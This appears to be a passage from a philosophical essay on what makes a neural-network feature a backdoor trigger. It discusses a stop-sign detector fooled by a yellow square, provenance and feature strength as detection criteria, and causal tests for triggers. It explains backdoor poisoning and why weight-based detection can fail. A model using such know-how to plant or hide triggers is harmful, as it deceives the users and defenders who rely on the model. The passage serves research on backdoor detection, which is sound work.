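One view is that people's purposes determine which features are true, so nobody can identify them from the network alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition comes close to this view, because it counts a model as backdoored if it supports an adversarial task alongside its main one, and nothing in the weights marks either task as the main one. For example, Gu and colleagues' detector labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. If a road authority decided that a yellow square turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, the detector would be right and the square would be a true feature. The weights would be the same, so no probe or intervention on the network could detect the change.

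The opposing view is that a workable criterion is enough. One such criterion is provenance, under which a trigger is any cue that somebody planted. An investigator with access to records could apply it, since the records might show that the hats came from an image editor. Provenance separates hats from antlers even if the network responds to both in the same way. But an attacker can also exploit antlers, so a defender who wants to prevent wrong labels has to consider natural cues too.

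The other possible criterion is a feature's strength, which a defender can estimate from the training data without knowing anyone's intentions. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, strength usually identified the planted trigger. However, it would also flag the rare breed of dog as suspicious. Someone would then have to look at the pictures and decide whether the breed belongs there, which depends on what the classifier is for.

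I find the first view more convincing about the word "true", but the causal question doesn't depend on that word. An experimenter can name any two features, vary each, and see whether one determines the label regardless of the other. Her purposes matter when she chooses the features and when she calls the label wrong. If antlers produced "deer" on every horse, dog and cat she tried, they would override the animals' other features, even though nobody planted them.
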